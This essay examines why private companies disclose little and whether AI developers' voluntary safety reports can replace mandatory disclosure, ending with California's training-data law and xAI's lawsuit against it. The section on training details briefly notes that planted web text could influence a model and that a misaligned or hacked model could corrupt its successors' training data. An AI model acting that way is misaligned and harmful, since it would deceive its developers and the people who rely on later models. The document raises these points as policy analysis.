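# Why private companies disclose little, and whether voluntary AI safety reports can replace mandatory disclosure

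## What companies must disclose and what AI developers report

A private company is one whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange. In the United States, companies whose shares do trade on one, called listed companies, must publish audited accounts and report regularly to a federal regulator. A private company, even a very large one, generally does not have to disclose its revenue, losses, debts or plans.

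Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, fall on both sides of that line. They also hold information that ordinary accounts do not cover, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, what went wrong when customers used it, and how the company trained it. Much of what outsiders know about this comes from voluntary reporting, which no law requires and which the company can shorten, delay or stop. The question is whether such reports can replace mandatory disclosure. The law requires companies to make mandatory disclosures, either to the public or in confidence to an authority, and penalizes those that fail to do so.

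### Private and listed companies under US law

Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, a company that lists its shares on an exchange must register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees securities markets, and file reports from then on. The main forms, listed in Ward and Smith's *Exchange Act Registration and Reporting Triggers*, are the 10-K, the 10-Q and the 8-K. The 10-K is an annual report with audited accounts, and the 10-Q is a shorter quarterly one. The company files an 8-K within days of an important event, such as a merger or the departure of its chief executive.

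A company can also come under this system without listing. Section 12(g) of the act applies to any company that, on the last day of its financial year, has more than $10 million in total assets and a class of equity securities (usually its ordinary shares) held by either 2,000 holders of record or 500 holders of record who are not accredited investors. "Accredited investors" is the SEC's term for institutions and for people with the wealth, income or credentials to take larger risks. The company then has 120 days from the end of the year to register, as the SEC explained when it wrote these figures into its rules. The text of Rule 12g-1 that FindLaw gives as current in January 2025 has the same figures. According to Cooley GO's *What is the 500 stockholder rule*, a company that meets these thresholds must file the same reports as a listed one, even if it has never held a public offering.

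A company can exceed the asset threshold and still not have to file with the SEC if it has too few shareholders. *Why Regulate Private Firm Disclosure and Auditing?* (Minnis and Shroff, 2017) cites research on confidential tax returns from 2008 to 2010, which found about 70,000 such American firms in any given year with at least $10 million in assets. The paper names the grain trader Cargill, the conglomerate Koch Industries and Uber, which has since gone public, among the multi-billion-dollar companies with no public disclosure duty.

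So the number of owners decides whether a company must disclose, and the law counts owners in ways that keep the number low. Shares held through a broker generally appear under the broker's name, as Ward and Smith point out, so many real owners can count as a single holder of record. Until 2012 the limit was 500 holders of any kind. Minnis and Shroff repeat a report that Facebook went public because its employees' share sales were pushing it over that limit, not because it wanted to raise money on the stock market. In 2012 Congress raised the limit in the Jumpstart Our Business Startups Act, which also excludes from the count most people who received their shares as part of their pay. An AI developer that pays thousands of staff partly in stock can therefore stay under the limit for a long time.

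Private American firms rarely choose to publish financial reports, whatever their size. Minnis and Shroff note that most medium-to-large ones do not produce audited accounts under the standard American accounting rules. Some give a sales figure to *Forbes* for its ranking of the largest private companies, or supply data to credit bureaus. All those with limited liability file tax returns, but these are confidential. Banks are the main exception, because their regulators collect and publish their accounts. The usual explanation for not publishing is that firms fear how rivals would use the figures.

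Most other countries tie financial disclosure to limited liability, the rule that a company's owners can lose no more than they put in. A British limited company above a certain size must have its accounts audited and publish them, even if it has a single owner and no debts. Across Europe, Minnis and Shroff report, most firms of material size (for example, those with assets of €5 million and 50 employees) must do the same, and smaller ones usually have to publish something. Germany and Denmark have generally set the highest size thresholds, and Ireland and France the lowest. Canada resembles the United States, as does China to a lesser extent. American secrecy is thus a policy choice, though it is hard to call it the wrong one, because Minnis and Shroff knew of no research that established whether the benefits of making private firms report exceed the costs.

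Minnis and Shroff also consider defining a public company by how much of society's resources it controls. Under that definition, OpenAI would be a public company regardless of who its shareholders were. They set the idea aside, partly because there is no agreed measure of a firm's impact. California's AI law comes closer to this approach because it assigns the heaviest duties to developers based on their computing power and revenue, regardless of whether their shares trade.

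The disclosure duties of listed companies may shrink. On 19 May 2026 the SEC published two sets of proposals to loosen them. Walsh, Zepralka and Pinedo's *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations* connects the proposals with SEC chairman Paul Atkins's ambition to "make IPOs great again". (An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public.) One change would give newly listed companies at least five years of lighter reporting, according to A&O Shearman's *SEC proposes sweeping reforms to public company filer status framework*. If it passes in that form, the AI companies that listed in 2026 would presumably benefit. A separate SEC proposal would let listed companies report twice a year instead of every quarter. It was still a proposal on 24 November 2026, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual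 Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* argued that the SEC had overstated the benefits and understated the harms.

### Which AI developers are listed

Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have been publicly traded for many years. The other best-known American AI developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were all private until the middle of 2026.

xAI reached the market first, inside a rocket company. SpaceX, which like xAI was Elon Musk's, had recently merged with it when it raised $75 billion in its IPO, as Ruwitch (2026), in *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*, reported. SpaceX had spent 24 years as a private company, and its shares were due to start trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 12 June, according to Jewett and Hill (2026), in *SpaceX Set for IPO, Banking on Faith in Elon Musk*. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, listed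 on 19 November. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in all, the largest IPO on record, and ended its first day with a market value of roughly $1.75 trillion. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) describes it as the first major AI lab to go public, which is fair if one treats SpaceX as mainly a space business.

OpenAI is still private. It submitted a confidential draft prospectus to the SEC on 8 June 2026, but Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* that the company had not decided on timing and might stay private longer. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing that year, saying that "given everything happening with safety" it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public". Garfinkle (2026) took the safety fears seriously in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has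 been pushed to 2027*, but wondered whether they were also easier to talk about than present concerns.

News coverage of OpenAI's finances shows what private status means in practice. On 4 December 2026, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on anonymous sources, that the company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion. Annualised revenue is revenue for some period, which may be a quarter, a month or a single day, scaled up to a year. OpenAI would not explain how it calculates its figure. An unnamed source also provided an estimate that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet. AI stocks fell on the day of the report, so investors in other companies were trading on numbers that nobody outside OpenAI could check. OpenAI plans to list in 2027.

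Anthropic was somewhat more forthcoming before it went public. Its Transparency Hub, a web page last updated in July 2026, mentions a practice of disclosing the company's funding rounds, the investors who took part and the resulting valuation. Readers could learn from these what investors thought Anthropic was worth, but not what it earned or lost.

In China, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and ByteDance were still private at the start of 2026, while Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong that January. Two younger American companies, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, were also private, as was Mistral in France. Mistral is a French limited company subject to European accounting rules, so in principle it must disclose more about its finances to the public than OpenAI must.

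### What developers know about safety

The debate over AI disclosure is mostly about three kinds of information that don't appear on a balance sheet. One is safety evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous or behaves in ways its developer did not intend. For example, a developer might ask biologists to judge whether a model's answers would help a novice grow a pathogen.

Incident data are records of what went wrong after people or other software began using a model, and of near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. For example, a developer's record of a criminal using its model to break into a hospital's network would be incident data. Some incidents happen out of public view during internal deployment, when a developer uses a model inside the company, often before releasing it.

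Training details concern how the developer made the model, such as how much computing power training took and where the training text came from.

Most of what developers publish on these matters appears in system cards and safety frameworks. A system card, also called a model card, accompanies a model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic says its cards report the model's scores on standard tests of ability, its known limitations, the results of safety evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and some information on training. A safety framework is a company policy that states which risks the developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given threshold. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is called the Frontier Safety Framework.

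Anthropic has two safety frameworks. It published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and revised it most recently in February 2026. The policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI (systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and for the automation of research, including AI research. When a model crosses a threshold, the company is supposed to add safeguards. Anthropic wrote the other document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025 to comply with regulations including SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. It covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI and loss of control over it; and harmful manipulation. It also explains how the company protects its models from theft and responds to safety incidents. The two documents overlap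 a good deal, but Anthropic still calls the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and can rewrite it, as it did in February.

Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months, which set out how a model might cause harm, what the company is doing about it and whether development should continue. The company's board receives the reports, and outside parties review them. Anthropic's list of publications on its models doesn't include incidents, although the company collects reports of them. Staff have an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its safety commitments, and users can write in about safety problems. Some of this information may appear in research posts or risk reports, but that is largely up to the company. This description is based on Anthropic's own account of its practice, and other developers publish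 less or arrange it differently.

### Public reports and confidential filings

Whether the law requires a disclosure is a separate question from whether the public sees it. System cards began as voluntary public documents, although state laws now require some of their contents. A company's 10-K is compulsory and public, while its tax return is compulsory but confidential. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to report critical safety incidents, and those reports can also be confidential. Developers also share some information privately without being required to. Anthropic lets two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test its models, and it exchanges information about risks with other developers through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum.

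No law requires a company to seek a listing, but one that does must file a registration statement, which it can first submit to the SEC as a confidential draft. When Anthropic announced its draft, it said that the filing gave it the option to go public after the SEC finished its review, and that it had not yet set a price or a number of shares. The public can read the document only if the company goes ahead with the listing. The SEC has had a draft from OpenAI since June 2026. Such drafts normally contain detailed accounts, but the press has had to work from leaks.

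Some people think voluntary safety reports can replace mandatory disclosure, because customers and investors reward openness and it helps a developer's reputation. Others think the law must require disclosure, because developers have the least reason to volunteer the facts that matter most to outsiders. Still others doubt that either kind of report is worth much until someone independent can check it against what the developer knows.

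## Why private firms keep their figures to themselves

Nearly all private American firms keep their figures to themselves. Economists argued in the early 1980s that if customers and investors reward openness, firms should publish their figures without a law to make them. In its purest form, this theory predicts that almost no firm will stay silent. Explanations for private firms' silence focus on the drawbacks of publishing and how little these firms gain from it.

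### Why silence should unravel

Suppose an owner wants to sell a firm and knows what it is worth, while buyers know only that its value is between 0 and 100, with every figure equally likely. The owner can prove the value at no cost by showing audited accounts, or can say nothing, but cannot lie. If every owner said nothing, buyers would offer the average, 50. The owner of a firm worth 80 would then show the accounts to get a better price, and so would every other owner with a firm worth more than 50. Buyers would realize that the remaining firms are worth 25 on average and lower their offer to 25. Owners of firms worth between 25 and 50 would then show their accounts too, the offer would drop to 12.5, and so on until only the owners of worthless firms had nothing to gain by disclosing.

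Economists call this unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981, writing mainly about sellers of goods rather than company accounts. Even without a regulator, silence lowers the price an owner gets, because buyers treat it as bad news. Minnis and Shroff set out the policy conclusion that if a firm bears the cost of its own secrecy, it already has a reason to disclose and no rule is needed.

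However, this argument holds only if disclosure is free and truthful, buyers know that the owner has the information, and the owner cares what buyers think the firm is worth.

### A cost of disclosure

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure, c, to the model, which can represent the damage rivals do with the information. Firms worth less than some cut-off, t, stay silent, so buyers offer the average value of that group, t/2. An owner at the cut-off does equally well either way, so t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c. If disclosure costs 10, every firm worth less than 20 stays silent and buyers offer 10 for it. The owner of a firm worth 18 would have only 8 left after disclosing, so he stays silent and can get 10. Silence still lowers what buyers offer, but they no longer assume that the firm is worthless.

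That example assumes that the owner gains the full amount of any rise in the firm's valuation. This is roughly true of an owner who is selling, but one who has no plans to sell, and whose investors have already seen the accounts, gains much less from impressing outsiders. Suppose, as an illustration that goes beyond Verrecchia's model, that the owner of an unlisted firm gains only a quarter of any rise. The condition at the cut-off becomes (t − t/2)/4 = c, so t = 8c, and with a cost of 10 the cut-off rises from 20 to 80. Buyers now value silent firms at 40. A firm worth 70 could raise its valuation by 30 by disclosing, but its owner would gain only 7.5, less than the cost of 10. Only the top fifth of firms disclose. If the owner's share of the gain fell to a fifth, no firm would disclose.

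The quarter is an invented figure, and nobody has measured the real one. But the arithmetic shows that even modest harm from disclosure is enough to keep a private firm silent if it has little to gain by disclosing.

### Doubt about what the firm knows

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling can stop even when disclosure is free, if outsiders cannot tell whether the firm has the information. Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed this result further in 1988.

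Suppose there are 200 firms with the same spread of values as before, and half have no evidence of their own value. These 100 have nothing to disclose and are worth 50 on average. Of the other 100, those worth less than a cut-off t also stay silent. There are t such firms, worth t/2 on average. Buyers cannot tell the two groups apart, so they offer every silent firm the average value of all silent firms, (100 × 50 + t × t/2) / (100 + t). An informed owner stays silent whenever the firm is worth less than that offer, so the offer must equal t. This gives t² + 200t = 10,000, so the cut-off is about 41.

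So informed firms worth less than about 41 stay silent, although disclosure would cost them nothing. If nine firms in ten had the information instead of half, the cut-off would fall to about 24. Doubt protects the firms with bad news, and the protection shrinks as outsiders become surer that a firm must know. (Some later models also let the firm decide whether to find out, for instance by testing its products.)

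A private firm may disclose no financial accounts because it never prepared any, though this explanation fits small firms better than large ones. *Private Firms and the Economic Role of Accounting*, a research review by Bernard and Sutherland (2025), cites a survey in which only 20% of small American businesses said they used financial statements. Someone who asks a small builder for accounts and gets none cannot tell whether the builder is hiding them or never prepared them. Cargill has annual revenue of more than $30 billion, so nobody would assume it had no accounts to share.

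### Owners and lenders already have the figures

A listed company publishes accounts largely because its shareholders are numerous, change daily and cannot ask the finance director for figures themselves. Private firms have fewer investors, who change less often, and the majority owner often runs the business. As Minnis and Shroff point out, lenders, suppliers and large customers also want a private firm's figures, but they can ask for them directly.

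Investors and lenders often ask private companies for financial information directly. Bernard and Sutherland describe a survey of American companies that raise money under Regulation D, a set of exemptions that lets firms sell shares to accredited investors without registering with the SEC. Of those that answered, 97% had privately given information to a prospective investor, and 69% had provided financial statements. After the investment, many firms reported to their investors monthly, more often than the SEC requires of listed companies. One study in the review found that banks requested financial statements for only about half of their loans to small and medium-sized firms, and tax returns seemed to serve as a substitute.

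The best evidence on what accounts American private firms prepare comes from confidential tax returns. Since 2008, firms with at least $10 million in assets have had to state on their returns which accounting standards they follow and whether their statements are audited. In 2010 private firms of this size outnumbered listed ones by eighteen to one, and by three to one among firms with revenue of at least $100 million. *The Silent Majority* (Lisowsky and Minnis 2020) found that nearly two-thirds of private firms with at least $10 million in assets had no audited statements. Those with audited statements tended to be larger and to have more owners, outside debt and supplier credit, which suggests that firms prepare such accounts when owners, lenders or suppliers want to see them. Young, growing and research-heavy firms were also more likely to have audited statements.

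At least a third of the firms in the study have audited statements. The study did not measure whether firms publish their accounts, but publication is rare, so few if any of these firms put their statements on a website. The cost of preparing accounts cannot be what stops them.

Private firms have also come to need the stock market less. Elisabeth de Fontenay, a law professor at Duke, describes a "disclosure bargain" in American securities law, in which companies disclosed their finances in return for access to the largest and cheapest source of capital. Regulators began to relax the limits on private fundraising in 1982, and de Fontenay argued in 2017 that the bargain had largely disappeared, according to Chicago Booth's *Is the US Economy ‘Going Dark’?*. John Coates of Harvard thinks that it survives on different terms. Twitter filed detailed quarterly reports with the SEC until Elon Musk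 bought it in October 2022 and took it private, according to the same article. By then, SpaceX had reached a valuation of $100 billion on private money. SpaceX's record offering in 2026, and Anthropic's after it, suggest that Coates has a point, at least for companies that need tens of billions of dollars at once.

Publishing information can help a private firm raise capital. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Public Financial Statements Influence Venture Capital and Private Equity Financing?* (2021) describes research in which public accounts helped private firms get funding even where investors had plenty of private information. Bernard and Sutherland report that in the European Union, private equity investment rose where the law required more disclosure and auditing, while venture capital, which funds younger companies, rose with audit requirements. Firms on crowdfunding sites, which cannot speak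 privately with every backer, raise money more easily when they post accounts, even unaudited ones. American private firms also advertise awards, such as a place on a list of fast-growing companies, and those that do go on to raise more equity and fail less often. Better firms presumably win more awards, so the publicity may not explain all of the difference.

### What rivals, customers and suppliers can do with accounts

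Economists use the term "proprietary cost" for the harm a firm suffers when rivals, customers, suppliers or litigants use what it discloses. A competitor that sees a high profit margin in a little-noticed part of the market may move in. A customer that sees the same margin may ask for a discount, and a supplier that sees the firm is short of cash may want payment in advance.

Minnis and Shroff asked firms about these worries in the autumn of 2016. They emailed 557,160 addresses in 34 European countries, and 2,032 firms answered at least one question. The concern that firms most often rated as important was competitors seeing how much debt they had (42%), followed by competitors seeing their performance (39%) and customers or suppliers seeing it (33%). The fears have some basis, since 48% of the firms had downloaded a competitor's accounts, 46% a customer's and 37% a supplier's.

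Only 0.43% of the firms that received the emails replied. They were similar in size to the rest, with 18 employees on average. Large private companies such as Cargill or OpenAI may have different worries about disclosure.

A study of how German firms behaved is consistent with the finding that firms worried most about their debts. Germany had required limited companies to publish accounts since 1987, but local courts rarely enforced the rule and only about 10% of firms complied. In November 2006, under pressure from the European Commission, Germany passed a law that introduced a central monitor and real penalties, and compliance rose to about 90%. Researchers could then see the accounts that firms had been withholding. In *Is the risk of product market predation a cost of disclosure?*, Bernard (2016) examined 31,305 of the larger firms, 55% of which had avoided disclosure until enforcement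 was imminent.

Bernard hypothesized that financially weak firms withhold their figures because they fear predation, in which a rival cuts prices or spends heavily to drive them out of the market. The rival needs to know how long the weaker firm can hold out. Bernard cites an American court case in which a Sacramento cable company, during a price-cutting campaign, assessed a new competitor's finances in internal memos and discussed sending a message to the competitor's bankers.

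The German data support this, though the effect is not large. Bernard measured each firm's financial weakness by its debt, less its cash, compared with the industry average. Firms one standard deviation weaker than average were 3.7 percentage points more likely to have hidden their accounts than firms one standard deviation stronger than average. The effect grew with debt, and firms two standard deviations weaker than average were 8.3 points more likely to have hidden their accounts than firms at the average. The effect was also larger for firms that were smaller or less profitable than their rivals, or that faced a listed competitor. It was smaller in industries where firms sign sales contracts in advance, because these contracts make a price war less useful. British firms, whose disclosure rules had been in force for decades, showed no such pattern.

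Bernard also found that among the firms that had hidden their accounts, financial weakness went with a steeper later decline, for example in market share. Disclosure may have helped strong rivals drive out efficient firms that were merely short of cash. Minnis and Shroff raise another possibility, that it helped ordinary competition remove inefficient firms. The first explanation would be a reason to protect secrecy and the second a reason to end it, but the data do not distinguish them well.

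Successful firms also withhold figures. When British law let medium-sized private companies leave sales or the cost of sales out of their published accounts, the more profitable ones were more likely to do so, as were those facing stronger competition, according to research that Bernard and Sutherland review. This matters for unravelling because outsiders cannot tell whether a silent firm is hiding weakness from a predatory rival or a lucrative niche from imitators. Bernard notes that hiding works only if outsiders cannot tell the difference. If only weak firms stayed silent, outsiders would know that a silent firm was weak.

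Observational studies like these can't easily rule out other differences between firms that hide their figures and firms that don't. Gassen and Muhn (2024), in *Financial Transparency of Private Firms*, avoided this problem with a field experiment. German law allows very small firms to restrict access to their published accounts. From a sample of more than 25,000 firms, the researchers told a randomly chosen group about this option. They report in a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Is Financial Disclosure Worth It for Private Firms?*, that the informed firms were 15% more likely to restrict access to their next accounts, and that many kept doing so in later years. Firms whose message mentioned competitors as possible readers were significantly more likely to restrict access.

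This experiment is the cleanest evidence that worry about competitors changes what firms disclose, because firms received their messages at random. It does not show that competitors would have done any damage, and a message that mentions competitors may create some of the worry the experiment measures. The results also fit poorly with the models of Verrecchia and Dye, which assume that every firm knows its options and has weighed them, whereas many firms in the experiment had apparently been publishing only because they did not know they could stop.

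Some firms limit their size to avoid disclosure, which gives a rough idea of how much they value privacy. Bernard and Sutherland cite an estimate that about 8% of the European firms that would otherwise be just above a size threshold for disclosure hold down their assets, sales or staff numbers to stay below it. They also report that in the United States, private biopharmaceutical firms became more likely to go public after a reform made companies disclose their clinical trials. The likely reason is that rivals could now see the trials anyway, so going public would reveal less new information.

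But the evidence for proprietary costs has weaknesses. Firms have an incentive to cite competition when they actually want to avoid scrutiny of how they are run, a problem that Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke (2019) acknowledge at the outset of *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation*. For example, some companies preparing to go public use legal options to withhold details of executive pay and to file confidentially. Their shares tend to be underpriced at the offering and volatile afterwards, and Bernard and Sutherland think some of these companies may be trying to escape monitoring.

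Measurement is another difficulty. Many studies test whether firms disclose less in industries dominated by a few companies, but they measure that dominance using only listed companies. That measure has a correlation of just 13% with one built from US census data on all firms, and some well-known findings, including ones about voluntary disclosure, depend on which measure the researcher uses. In their review, Bernard and Sutherland describe the evidence on basic accounting choices by private firms as scattered and often dated. They also say it is unclear whether the fear of predation extends to listed companies, which have easier access to cash. Bernard wrote the German study, so he has no obvious reason to play down that fear.

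### Privacy, lawsuits and paperwork

Some reasons for secrecy are personal, since a family firm's accounts reveal roughly how rich the family is. In the European survey, 31% of firms said an important concern was that neighbours, friends or relatives might see their performance. Minnis and Shroff asked 25 representatives of accounting standard-setters a similar question, and only 16% thought firms would care. Owners' expectations of privacy also vary from place to place, but economists have barely studied this. A company with hundreds of outside investors has less of this privacy to protect, although its founders may still not want others to know what they own.

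Publishing a company's figures can also provoke a reaction from customers. When Australia began publishing information from large companies' tax returns, private firms were more likely than listed ones to take steps to avoid being included. Bernard and Sutherland mention some evidence of a consumer backlash, which also fell more on private firms. Private firms then paid slightly more tax, while listed companies paid slightly less.

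Of the reasons for private firms to withhold their figures, the risk of lawsuits has the least evidence behind it. A firm that publishes a figure can be sued by anyone who relied on it and lost money, and a plaintiff can use the firm's accounts to judge how much it could pay. Bernard and Sutherland list this risk among the drawbacks of disclosure, but the European survey did not ask about it, and most of what economists know about disclosure and litigation comes from listed companies. The threat of a lawsuit can also make disclosures more believable, because people have little reason to believe a firm that can say anything without consequence. On Kickstarter, a website where entrepreneurs raise money from the public, backers gave more weight to what entrepreneurs disclosed when the legal risk of misrepresentation was higher.

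Preparing accounts takes money and time, and much of the cost is fixed, so the burden is greatest for small firms. But this burden is only part of the reason firms withhold their accounts. In the survey, 30% of firms called the time needed to comply with a publication rule an important concern, a lower share than for any of the worries about who might read the accounts. The German firms Bernard studied had to prepare full accounts for their shareholders whether or not they published them, so withholding them saved very little work.

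An audit costs much more than publishing accounts, and 60% of the audited firms that answered said it cost more than they were willing to pay. Yet about 65% of audited firms said they already bought audits voluntarily or would keep buying them if the law did not require it. Only about 36% of the firms that published accounts said the same about publication. It seems that many small firms will pay to have their figures checked for a bank or a shareholder but would rather not show them to anyone else.

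### What happens when the law makes private firms publish

If disclosure hurts the firms that make it, compulsory disclosure should affect the economy. Breuer and colleagues looked for effects on innovation, where secrets are worth most. European countries set different size limits above which firms must report, and a given limit catches more firms in industries that need large factories. The researchers applied every country's limits to the same Europe-wide spread of firm sizes, so that differences in how many firms had to report came from the rules and not from local economic conditions. They then compared the result with confidential survey data on innovation from up to 26 countries between 2000 and 2018.

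Where the disclosure rules applied to an extra 10% of an industry's firms, the share of firms that innovated was lower by about 5% of its average. The industry's total spending on innovation did not fall. Smaller firms spent less, but a few mostly larger firms spent more, seemingly in part because they could learn from what the others had to publish. Profit margins also fell, which is consistent with publication having exposed profitable niches. In a separate test of the German enforcement law's effects, the number of patents fell among firms that faced almost no competition in their local market.

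The survey counts anything new to the firm as an innovation, including an improved process that everyone else already uses, so the 5% does not mean 5% fewer inventions. The study also cannot show whether society ended up worse off. The shift towards large firms may be partly due to the rules themselves, because the largest companies had to report everywhere and only the smaller ones faced a change. But the study is better evidence of proprietary costs than a survey of opinions, because it shows changes in what firms do.

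Forcing private firms to publish their accounts also affects listed companies. In *How Does Private Firm Disclosure Affect Demand for Public Firm Equity?* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Jinhwan Kim and Marcel Olbert compared how much of their accounts private firms disclosed in different countries and industries between 2005 and 2017 with what foreign investors did next. Where private firms disclosed 28 percentage points more of the possible items, foreign demand for shares of listed companies in the same industry was 13% to 16% lower the following year. Foreign takeovers of private firms and venture capital investment in them were 14% to 27% higher. In *By Revealing More, Private Firms May Lure Investors Away From Public Equity*, Overfelt (2022) reported a later estimate that 10% more disclosure was associated with a 4.3% fall in demand for listed shares, or $358 million.

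These are correlations, and the researchers could not follow individual investors' money from one kind of firm to the other. The sample contains no American companies, because private ones there disclose too little to measure. Still, the study complicates the claim that a private firm gains nothing by publishing its accounts. Investors seem to read private firms' accounts when they can get them, and listed companies then lose some of their advantage.

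Other firms also benefit from published figures. Minnis and Shroff describe research finding that private American firms made better investment decisions in industries with more listed companies, apparently because they could learn from the listed companies' reports. In Britain, where private firms publish too, the number of listed companies made no difference. A firm deciding whether to publish has no reason to consider what others would learn from its figures, or harm to people outside the business.

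That may explain the European firms' survey answers. Of those that published accounts, 62% did so only because the law required it. Yet when the researchers described the American system, only 43% wanted their own country to adopt it. Minnis and Shroff think the firms dislike disclosing alone but find disclosure useful when everyone has to do it. They also suggest that some firms are glad their competitors must disclose too, because the competitors lose more from it.

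## Which reasons for secrecy apply to safety information

Private firms mostly hide their accounts because rivals, customers, suppliers and litigants could use them. An AI developer can give some of the same reasons for hiding how it trained a model, what its safety tests found and what went wrong after release. It can also argue that a stranger might use the information to hurt people, a reason with no real counterpart in finance.

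*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the AI industry. It found gaps in what the public knows about where developers get their data, how they test models before release, what safety and security practices they follow, and what effects the models have once people use them.

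### Training details

In January 2026, xAI asked a court to stop California from enforcing a law on training data. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) explains what a rival could gain from training details. xAI argued that a model is only as good as its data, so developers search hard for good sources that their competitors do not use. For example, many developers might collect legal documents from court websites, but one that also collects them from less obvious sites, or assembles a private set of lawyers' briefs, may produce a model that is better at law. If xAI named its sources, it argued, competitors would get the ones they lacked. They could also work out from the size of its datasets how much they were missing, and from its cleaning methods which data it thinks improve a model most.

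This is plausible, although xAI was trying to win a case and relied on declarations it had submitted itself. But the harm depends on how much detail a developer gives. A rival could learn a good deal from a list of licensed medical archives, but nothing from the phrase "public web pages".

Information about computing power is also sensitive, mainly before a model is released. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn that details of how a company divides its computing power could alert competitors to a new training run well before release. News that a company had moved much of its computing power to internal research could also push others to do the same, which might make everyone less careful. They suggest publishing summary figures and giving the details to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality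 agreements.

Training methods are valuable too, but they are harder to keep secret because researchers change jobs. xAI sued OpenAI over trade secrets after eight of its employees left for OpenAI at around the same time. A federal judge dismissed the case twice, holding that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. Rivals presumably learn some of a company's methods by hiring its researchers, regardless of what the company publishes.

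Developers also face copyright risk, because they have trained models on books, lyrics and magazines without the owners' consent, and American courts have not settled when this is lawful. One judge held that Meta's training on copyrighted books was fair use. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reported that the 13 authors who had sued asked for permission to appeal, pointing to rulings that had already diverged. Music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics, and Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that a judge called the company's fair-use arguments "slippery".

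A detailed list of training sources would help copyright owners sue, because they can do little until they know that a model was trained on their work. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a case in which Meta had identified only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, that it used for training. The judge said it seemed "rather fanciful" that there were no others. A company that discloses so little to a court is unlikely to volunteer more to the public. Owners who sue can often see training data under a court order that keeps it confidential, and xAI cites such orders as proof that the data are valuable secrets.

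A company that fears copyright suits may find it easier to cite competition as its reason for secrecy, as some private firms do when they want to avoid scrutiny. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) objects that xAI took personal data and copyrighted material from other people and now calls it a trade secret. xAI's claim, however, is that its choice and mixture of sources is secret, and American courts have accepted that a new combination of public information can be a trade secret.

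Training details are less useful to attackers, although someone who knew which websites a developer collects data from could plant text there to influence the model. The details matter for safety because developers use existing models to produce training data for new ones. Charnock and colleagues point out that a misaligned or hacked model could corrupt the data its successors learn from. An outsider trying to trace a fault would need to know which models helped train which others.

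### California's training-data law and the xAI lawsuit

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), signed in September 2024 and in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish some of this information. Anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system, meaning one that produces text, images or other content, must post a "high-level summary" of its training data. The law has no size threshold and covers systems released since January 2022, including free ones (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

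The summary required by California's AI training disclosure law must cover twelve topics, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists in full. They include the datasets' owners or sources, their size (which can be given as a range), whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. Developers must also describe any cleaning of the data and give the dates of collection and first use. The law doesn't require anything about computing power, safety tests or incidents. It also sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to sue under its general law against unfair competition.

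xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It described its training data as "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. The company made three arguments, and the first was about property. The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and in 1984 the Supreme Court recognized that trade secrets can count as property. To have a trade secret under California law, a company must hold information that is valuable because others do not know it, and must have tried to keep it secret. xAI says it does both. Its staff sign confidentiality terms, for example, and can see only the datasets they need. Since a secret loses its value once it is public, xAI argues that compulsory publication amounts to taking it.

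The outcome of this argument depends on how much detail the state wants. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries without suing. Both summaries are fairly general. OpenAI's lists broad categories such as public material, partner data, user information and synthetic data (data generated by an AI system). xAI also posted a limited summary as a precaution, but says the state might find it insufficient. If California accepts summaries like these, xAI will struggle to show that the law harms it. Sokhansanj thinks the law's reach back to 2022 helps xAI, because companies built those earlier datasets before they knew they would have to describe them.

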